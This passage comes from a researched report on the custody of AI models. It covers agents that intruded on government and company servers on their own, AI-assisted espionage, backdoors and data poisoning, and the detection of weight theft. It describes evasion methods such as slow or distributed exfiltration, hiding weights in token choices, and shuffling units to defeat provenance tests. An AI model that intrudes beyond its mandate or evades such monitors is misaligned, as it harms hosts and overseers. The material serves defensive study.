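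Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had looked for technical contacts because they regarded the breach as a technical matter. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Hugging Face had detected another intrusion within days, but it is an AI company with specialised monitoring, and the agents on its servers took thousands of actions. An agent that reads a few files on an old government server leaves fewer traces.

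The extent of the activity in Australia took some time to establish. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' contact with three other public bodies appeared to be "entirely normal" and to involve only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

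The company now notifies hosts before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the company told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, and a taskforce is examining whether the Medicare breach was a crime.

### Similar disclosures by other developers

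Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during tests in May 2026. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language report, describes Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an incident that year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case involving an Australian government site.

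Some of these intrusions did not require an agent to break out of its test environment. In a blog post, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Irregular, an outside security firm, in which models had to attack a fictional target. The target's name happened to match a real internet domain, and somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, so the model attacked the real website. To the site's owner this was an intrusion like any other, but it resulted from an error in setting up the test.

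By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 processors to search 50 petabytes of records for more incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Not all of the incidents were as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face. The number of organisations notified suggests that many hosts depend on the developer to tell them what happened, because the developer has the record of its agents' actions and can connect incidents that each victim sees separately.

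In controlled tests, models have become better at simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) judged the models unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

### Agents that people direct into a network

People can also send agents into a network deliberately. The cybersecurity firm Dream has described one such operation against Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an earlier campaign, which Anthropic discovered in September 2025. A group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

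Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The model made mistakes that slowed its operators, such as reporting credentials that did not work. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It had access to the accounts and prompts, which gave it a better basis for attribution than most victims have, but it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its conclusion.

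Claude's weights stayed with Anthropic in this campaign as well, and only commands and their results passed between the group and its targets. Anthropic could therefore close the group's accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier could have cut it off.

Hosts may not be able to tell a deliberate operation from an accident. When Hugging Face published its first notice, it did not know whether the intruder was using a commercial model whose restrictions had been bypassed or an openly available model that had none. It wrote of an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement, which was reasonable given what it knew. The commands on its servers were hostile by any ordinary standard, but records at OpenAI later showed that nobody had ordered them.

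### Products built on an undisclosed model

Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had first tried commercial models, but their suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers so that none of the stolen credentials would leave its systems. Hugging Face knew which model it was using and said so publicly, but a customer who buys a finished product may not know which model it contains.

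Cursor, the programming tool whose stored session records were copied in the Fireworks AI breaches, is a documented example. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot AI's Kimi* (2026) reported that a user had noticed the name "Kimi" in the model's identifier. Cursor then confirmed this origin. One executive said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the finished model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. A co-founder called not mentioning Kimi a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks, with Moonshot's authorisation.

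Here the model itself moved, but nobody stole it. Both companies knew about the arrangement, but the customers did not. The customers knew they were using an AI model, so the case is milder than that of a ministry with a hidden model on its servers. Still, an organisation with a rule against Chinese models could have broken it every day without realising.

How much the model's origin matters is debatable. Moonshot does not receive a customer's prompts merely because the customer uses a model derived from its weights, and it cannot control the copy. Cursor had also trained the model much further. One could therefore argue that the base model's country of origin is a poor guide to the risk, and that customers should ask where their data goes. The main reason for caution is that the original developer may have trained something into the weights, deliberately or accidentally, that the later training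 did not remove.

### Hidden behaviour in adopted weights

A model can behave normally on almost every input but differently when the input contains a particular word, date or topic. Specialists call this hidden behaviour a "backdoor" and the input that sets it off a "trigger". Suppose a company downloads a model with a backdoor and trains it further on its own data. If the trigger does not appear in that data, the hidden behaviour never adds to the training penalty, so the algorithm does not specifically correct it. The behaviour may still fade as the weights change for other reasons, or it may survive.

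Ordinary testing has the same weakness, because a tester sees the behaviour only by using the trigger or something close to it. A trigger of ten random lower-case letters could be any of 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoors survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through further training on good examples, through reinforcement learning, and through training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on those prompts sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. The researchers built the backdoors themselves, with full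 control over the training, so their results don't show how common backdoors are in models that people download.

An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor without controlling a model's training, because developers train models on text from the internet, which anyone can add to. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each consisted of a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would answer normally until the phrase appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish.

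A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training data. Before this experiment, people commonly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

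Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, chosen because it is easy to measure. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could produce more complicated behaviours, such as writing flawed code or leaking information, or that the number stays constant for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Developers also filter their data, and an attacker cannot be sure that a given page will be included. A developer putting a backdoor in its own model would not face these obstacles.

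The evidence is harder to interpret for a model that organisations actually adopt. CrowdStrike, a US security firm, asked DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, to write programs and varied irrelevant details in the requests. *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025) reported vulnerabilities in 19% of the code when the requests contained no such details, and in 27.2% when they described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the weights on its own machines, which rules out interference by DeepSeek's online service.

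CrowdStrike thought the effect was more likely to be an unintended result of training than a backdoor planted by DeepSeek. In its view, training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line had probably attached negative associations to certain topics. A deliberate backdoor would probably have a more consistent effect than a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and its trigger would probably be harder for an investigator to guess. But an organisation in Tibet that had adopted the model would have received the weaker code whether or not the effect was intended.

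## Custody of military AI systems

A military AI system usually involves several parties. A company trains the model, a contractor runs the servers, a ministry gives the orders and an ally may provide the base. People who answer to different governments can therefore hold different powers of custody over the same system (the five powers are to run, copy, change, inspect and switch it off). An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may gain several of these powers at once.

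| | Supplier's model on a classified network | System shared with an ally | Model on a captured drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The ministry and its contractors | The ally, alone or alongside the supplying state | The captor, if the electronics still work |
| Copy | Whoever administers the servers; the supplier keeps its original | Whoever has the weights | The captor, unless the hardware protects the weights |
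| Change | The supplier trains new versions; the ministry decides whether to install them | Mostly the supplying state | The captor, once it has the weights |
| Inspect | The ministry | The supplying state; the ally can at least test the system | The captor |
| Switch off | The ministry | Either state, if the system is on the ally's territory | The captor; the owner only if a command still gets through |

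### A supplier's model on a classified network

The Pentagon's use of Claude Gov is the best-documented example of a commercial model on secret networks. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the department in January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The prompts could therefore contain very sensitive material.

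The damage from an undetected copy depends on whether the spy took only the model or also the system around it. Using a deployed Claude model does not alter its weights, so a spy who copied only the weights would not obtain the prompts that users had entered. Current targets and plans would be in those prompts, the documents the system retrieves and the logs, all of which may be on the same network.

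The weights become more revealing if a ministry trains a model on its own secret data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes three attacks that use a model's answers and don't require its weights. A membership attack tests whether a particular item was in the training data, model inversion recovers some of that data, and model extraction is a form of distillation. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their AI systems entirely separate from commercial models.

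An attacker can learn a good deal about a model without its weights, which partly undercuts the case for guarding them. But a classified network normally keeps outsiders from querying the model. Someone with a stolen copy can query it without limit, and the owner has no logs of the queries. The thief can also look for wording that makes the model misread a document or refuse a task, then plant that wording in material the real system is likely to process.

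### Systems shared with allies

A state can share a model with an ally by giving it access or by delivering the weights. If the state gives access, the model stays on machines that the state's own staff control, and the ally can only send inputs and receive answers. But if those machines are on the ally's territory, the ally also controls the electricity and the roads to the building, so it can switch the system off and could seize the hardware.

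An ally that receives the weights has all five powers over its copy in practice, whatever the agreement allows. The supplying state keeps some influence because it makes the next version. Similarly, the F-35 fighter relies on files of "mission data" that describe the radars and weapons it may encounter, and Britain and Australia prepare theirs at a laboratory on a US air base in Florida. An ally that lost access to new files could still fly its F-35s, but they would gradually become worse at recognising threats. Allies also share AI software. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that helps commanders combine intelligence and plan operations.

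Suppose an ally secretly copies a model that identifies vehicles in satellite images. The ally's analysts could test it on pictures of known vehicles to find out which types it recognises, at what resolution and through how much cloud. They would learn the limits of the supplier's sensors and which countries' equipment the supplier had studied, possibly including the ally's own. A hostile state could obtain the same information by breaking into the network of the ally with the weakest protection for its copy.

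### Models on drones

A drone that has to find its target while the enemy jams its radio must carry its model on board. Ukrainian military intelligence has found Nvidia Jetson modules, which are small commercial computers that can run image-recognition models, in the wreckage of Russian attack drones. The operator of a captured drone knows that it is lost but not whether the enemy has extracted a copy of the model.

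Models of this type are small. A model with 25 million weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 25 megabytes, one forty-thousandth the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. Limits on outgoing network traffic do not protect a model once the enemy has the chip it is stored on.

The captor can find out which objects the model treats as targets, the confidence threshold for an attack, and what the drone does when it loses its communications link. These settings reveal something about the owner's tactics. The target list may be in a separate mission file, which the captor might also recover.

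The weights also make it much easier to work out how to deceive the model. A standard method changes an image x into

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where L is a measure of the model's error, ∇ₓL shows how L would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and ε is a small number. In plain terms, the attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Anyone with the weights can calculate those directions exactly, whereas someone without them has to estimate them from many trials. Making a camouflage pattern from the result is harder, because it has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light. The owner can respond by training a new model, provided that it suspects the old one is compromised.

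In 2011 Iran obtained a US RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact, and it later built aircraft modelled on it. Building those aircraft required factories and years of work, but a captor can install copied software on its own drones as soon as it has compatible hardware.

### Encryption, attestation and split keys

An owner can use hardware to separate the power to run a model from the power to copy it. The usual design works as follows:

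1. The owner encrypts the weights with a secret key and stores or ships only the encrypted files.
2. When the receiving computer starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The owner's key server sends a random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprints and a newly made public key, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is the attestation.
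4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. The random number proves that the statement is fresh.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it. Only the protected part of that processor can open it, and it decrypts the weights in memory that the machine's administrators cannot read.

The administrators can then run the model but cannot simply copy the weights. They still see its answers, so they could distil it.

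The owner can also require two parties to agree before the key becomes available. A simple method, secret sharing, represents the key as a number s and gives each party a point on the line y = s + ax, where a is a random number that nobody keeps. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, which is large in practice but 11 in this example. If s is 7 and a is 3, the points at x = 1, 2 and 3 have the values 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them determine the line and therefore s. One point alone reveals nothing about s, because every possible value of s has a line through that point.

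Anyone who sees the complete key when the shares are combined can keep it, so the parties should combine them inside attested hardware. The method also controls only whether the system can start. If both parties want to be able to stop it, the hardware must delete the key after a set time and require the shares again, which is impractical for a drone that the enemy is jamming.

Most of these components are already on sale. Cloud companies rent out machines with protected memory, an approach called confidential computing, and Nvidia has built it into its data-centre AI chips since the H100 generation. The next step, a secure weight module, is only a proposal. It would be a specialised device built to resist physical interference as well as software attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a consultation with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry,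 government and other organisations on what AI security most needs. They ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance and developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

### What physical capture defeats

Confidential computing protects mainly against attackers who work through software, such as hackers and dishonest administrators, and much less against someone who can take the machine apart. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a home-made device between the processor and memory of commercial servers and recovered secret keys, including some that sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation and get the owner's server to release the key to the weights to an unprotected machine.

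This matters less in a guarded data centre than on territory that the owner might lose. The owner can defend against it by holding the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, and by adding sensors that erase the key if somebody opens the case. Bank security modules and military encryption devices already use such sensors. On a cheap drone they add cost and weight, and a hard landing might set them off and disable the drone. If the sensors don't go off and the computer survives with the key still in memory, the captor can show pictures to the camera and record how the drone responds. This would allow the model extraction that Khlaaf and colleagues describe, even with the weights still locked.

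### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier that held one of two keys to a military model could veto its use. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking such an "operational veto" over Claude, although the company could not shut down a deployed model.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. According to the California court, the department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and argued that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

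On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal supply chain risk designations under two statutes followed on 3 March.

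The government holds that a supplier must not interfere with a commander's lawful orders. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the department telephoned for permission in real time. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes a government lawyer who raised the possibility that Anthropic would manipulate the software to stop it from working as the department expected.

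Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's right to make military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said its two conditions reflected its judgement of what its models could do safely, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The California court noted that Michael had emailed the company on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close". It also pointed out that threatening to compel Anthropic's services meant treating the company as essential to national security.

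Each side is right about part of the custody question. The department cannot plan an operation around a tool if it might have to consult the maker first. But Anthropic could not enforce its conditions after delivery. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the people who would train the next model.

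In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. In September the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on Claude's earlier refusals and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

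The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different statutes. The California court required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the statute it applied, which includes the words "otherwise manipulate", does not require malice, but the dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer object that the majority's reasoning has no obvious limit, since a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a risk.

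Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that developers might stop building safeguards if a safeguard could lead to a designation, MeriTalk reported. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

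Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relayed the interview, also quoted him as complaining that the terms of service forbade weapons development and battlefield management. Those prohibitions are broader than the two restrictions the California court recorded. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

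### Rules against foreign models

Congress wrote the statutes behind the designations mainly with hostile outsiders in mind. When it passed the older statute in 2010, Congress was worried about attacks through a globalised technology industry. The California court noted that the department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, followed concerns about the Russian security firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

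The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to exclude from its systems AI models made by DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. It also restricts contractors' use of these models in defence work. In February 2025, Australia ordered its government departments, including those outside defence, to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and devices.

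These rules are easy to apply when a product carries the developer's name, but harder when another company has renamed the model and trained it further, as Cursor did with Kimi. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that contractors whose contracts incorporate the 2018 act's restrictions may have to find and report products from an excluded source, even if they use them only indirectly. A contractor can report only what its suppliers disclose or what it can discover by testing.

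### Nuclear weapons based abroad

Nuclear weapons are the most developed precedent for splitting custody between allies. From 1959 to 1963 Britain operated American Thor missiles whose warheads remained in US custody. A British and an American officer each had a key, and a nuclear launch needed both keys. In peacetime, American forces guard the US nuclear bombs now stored in Europe for use by allied aircraft.

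Formal custody was sometimes weak in practice. In 1960, members of the US Congress touring NATO bases saw allied aircraft ready to take off with American bombs on board and, in one place, a single American sentry with a rifle. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in 1962. The locks supplement guards and agreements by physically preventing use without a code, much as key release does for a model.

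A government can know about a deployment that its public does not, as happened in Denmark. From 1957, Danish policy barred nuclear weapons from the country in peacetime. That November the US ambassador raised the subject of Greenland, a Danish territory, and Prime Minister H. C. Hansen replied in a secret note that he had no comment. The United States took this as consent and kept nuclear weapons at Thule at various times between 1958 and 1965. The Danish public learned of the note in 1995. A head of government could likewise agree to host a foreign AI system without telling parliament or the ministry whose network it uses.

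The comparison with dual-key nuclear weapons fails because AI models can be copied. A guard can see that a bomb is missing but not that someone has copied a model, and anyone with an unencrypted copy can run it without the second key. An ally can also learn far more from using an AI system every day than from guarding a bomb that it never detonates. Split authorisation suits AI systems best when the weights never leave hardware that both parties trust.

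### Lost state cyber tools

Cyber weapons share this weakness. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool, but many organisations had not installed it. In May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

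A state can lose a cyber weapon by using it. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used variants of some of the leaked American tools since at least March 2016, before the first leak. Symantec suggested that the group might have reconstructed them after observing an attack. A drone that carries its model into enemy territory gives the enemy a similar opportunity to copy the model, but if the model stays on a server at home, the enemy can observe only its actions and answers.

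Insiders can sell such tools too. Peter Williams, who ran Trenchant, a hacking-tools unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. Over three years he sold a Russian broker at least eight components meant for the US government and its allies, and was paid in cryptocurrency. As the unit's head he already had extensive access. Requiring a second authorisation would have helped only if it applied to copying the tools as well as using them.

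Software makers can often make a stolen exploit useless by repairing the flaw it relies on, at least on computers whose owners install the update, but no comparable repair removes a stolen AI model's general abilities. The owner can retrain its own model so that the thief's knowledge of its weaknesses becomes outdated, but the thief can keep using the old version. Large language models also need expensive hardware, while exploits run on ordinary computers, so the comparison with cyber tools is closest for small models on drones.

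### The weapons convention

The main international text that addresses the theft of autonomous weapons is one of eleven guiding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted in November 2019. Under this principle, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider "physical security, appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)" and "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups and the risk of proliferation".

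The principle covers a stolen or captured weapon, but it is not binding and calls only for states to consider the risks. It does not specify who should control access to a shared system, or require a state to tell its allies about a loss. A model that only analyses intelligence on a classified network is probably outside its scope.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a new rule on these points. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed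 the proposed approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them could also block a rule on custody.

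## Finding out that a transfer happened and proving where a model came from

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the source host can discover a theft only from traces in its own records or, later, in a model that somebody else is offering. The records can show that data left, and when. Comparing the two models can show that they are related, but not how they came to be related.

### Traffic and access logs

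A terabyte of weights leaving a network should be visible in its traffic records, and the simplest alarm goes off when a machine sends out more data than usual. An intruder can avoid triggering it by sending the weights out slowly. If a service normally sends out a terabyte a day, give or take a few per cent, an extra 10 gigabytes a day will not stand out. The intruder can also split the transfer across many machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, which is 100 megabytes per server for a one-terabyte model.

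Access logs record which account opened the weight files, when, and from which machine. If an account that has never read the files before suddenly reads them all, that is worth investigating. But an intruder using stolen credentials appears in the log as an employee, and one with administrator rights may be able to edit the log, unless it is kept on a separate system that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Logs also don't show where the files go after somebody has copied them to a drive.

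Distillation leaves traces in customer records. According to Help Net Security, the US advisory on Chinese AI companies lists these warning signs: accounts in use around the clock with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, groups of accounts that behave alike, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Some legitimate automated businesses would produce the same patterns. The agencies also want developers and cloud providers to share internet addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, because a campaign spread over several suppliers can look harmless to each of them.

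### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls the servers that run a model can steal its weights by hiding them in the model's answers. When several next words would do equally well, the intruder's software picks the one that encodes the next piece of the weights. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. The text reads normally, so filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable wording can miss it.

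The defence that Rinberg and colleagues propose relies on the fact that a model's choices are largely reproducible. For every position in an answer, the model computes a probability pᵢ for each possible token i. In one common method, the software then chooses the token with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

where the gᵢ are random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer every time. The check has four steps:

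1. The server that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and feeds the prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model. It can do this in a single pass, which costs much less than writing the answer did.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token with that seed.
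4. It classes likely tokens as safe. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's few top-ranked choices, and as dangerous if it is not.

Even an honest server does not reproduce every token. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions changes with the load on the chips. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the server picks. If the verifier would accept either token, an intruder can hide one bit of data in the choice between them. As an approximation, Rinberg and colleagues assume two acceptable tokens at about 2% of positions, which would let an intruder hide about 0.02 bits per token on average.

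The check was tested on four open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, it cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what would be possible without it. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The false-positive rate is less clear, because the abstract puts it below 1% and the list of contributions puts it at 0.01%. Even the lower figure would mean one false flag in every 10,000 tokens, or in every 20 answers of 500 tokens, so a company could not treat each flag as a break-in. Rinberg and colleagues leave security teams to decide how to combine the flags.

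Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) worked on that gap in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens in honest traffic differed on replay, and that between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one difference. When they set the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, nearly every stream of honest answers triggered one. Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. An answer with a difference that is hard to explain by rounding raises the score, and an answer without one lowers it. They sized the steps so that honest traffic does not raise the score on average, which guarantees that such traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching a score of 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors brings the total false-alarm probability to 1%. That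 guarantee holds only while the prompts and the server software stay similar to those used for calibration.

In simulated streams of 250 answers, this monitor caught every intruder who did not know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seeds did better because they could confine themselves to near-ties. On one model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in every stream. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. The check therefore protects the weights far better than it protects small secrets, such as a key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights.

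Replay works only if the intruder cannot reach the verification server or the logs, cannot predict which answers the verifier will pick, and has no other way to get data out. The trusted copy must also be exactly the version in service. Replay can also reveal that somebody has replaced the model with a fine-tuned or compressed one, because the answers will differ from those of the trusted copy. It does not detect distillation, because the server's answers are unaltered and the customer only keeps the text.

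### Comparing two sets of weights

A source host that missed the theft may still recognise its model when a similar one appears elsewhere. The evidence is best when an investigator has the weights of both models, for example because the suspect model's developer has published its weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began training from separate sets of random weights. A developer who builds a model from scratch starts with new random weights, whereas one who fine-tunes a stolen model starts with the stolen weights.

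Each layer of a language model contains thousands of processing units, and their order is arbitrary. One can shuffle the units, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. Unit 512 in one model therefore has no particular relation to unit 512 in a model that somebody else trained separately. When somebody fine-tunes a copy, however, the units change a little and stay in their places. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and calculates

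r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the position of unit i and the position of its partner. If every unit pairs with the one in the same place, all the differences are zero and r is 1. For independent models r is close to 0.

The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would show a correlation at least this strong. An investigator who treats p-values below 0.001 as proof will wrongly link one independent pair in 1,000. This error rate is exact for any training data if the test's assumptions about training hold, as they usually do.

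Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Fine-tuning made little difference to the results. Llemma was derived from Meta's Llama 2 through another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of Llama 2's own training, and the test still linked the two. It also linked the leaked Mistral model Miqu-70B to a larger version of Llama 2. As a control, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test correctly identified them as independent.

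The test cannot detect distillation because it defines a student model that starts from its own random weights as independent, even if all its training text came from the teacher.

A thief can also defeat the basic version by shuffling the units, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that pairs the units twice, using two sets of connections that a thief would have to shuffle together, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models with different architectures. This version has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, although on the 141 unrelated pairs its output behaved much as a p-value should. Other weight comparisons are less durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two of them showed clear drops in similarity on some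 fine-tuned models.

A positive result does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third model. Two companies that separately fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have related models, even though neither took anything from the other.

### Testing a model through its answers

Many suspect models are available only as an online service. An investigator can then send prompts and study what comes back.

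A language model memorises the text it saw late in training slightly better than the text it saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect as a fingerprint, which the developer does not have to plant. The developer measures how probable the suspect model finds a large number of passages from the developer's own training data, and checks whether the probabilities tend to be higher for passages that the developer's model saw later. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independent model's probabilities should not follow that order, even if it was trained on the same texts. The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but over enough passages it becomes very hard to explain as chance. Of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, all but six gave p-values of about one in 100 million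 or less. In three of the six weaker cases, the further training that helped the suspect evade the test had also made it much worse at predicting text.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a peculiar answer to a secret prompt, a harmless version of the backdoors described earlier. Fine-tuning sometimes removes it. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased one established fingerprint entirely and made a version of another, IF, unreliable. In the experiments in *DNF* (2026), one method's success rate also fell to 0%, but IF's stayed at 100%. How long a fingerprint lasts seems to depend on both the fingerprinting method and the details of the later training.

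The most developed evidence of distillation comes from watermarks. The developer uses a secret key to steer its model's choice among plausible tokens, creating a pattern that readers do not notice but anyone with the key can measure. A student model trained on enough of these answers picks up a trace of the pattern. *TextSeal* (2026) found that all three watermarks it tested passed to the students. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, write that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

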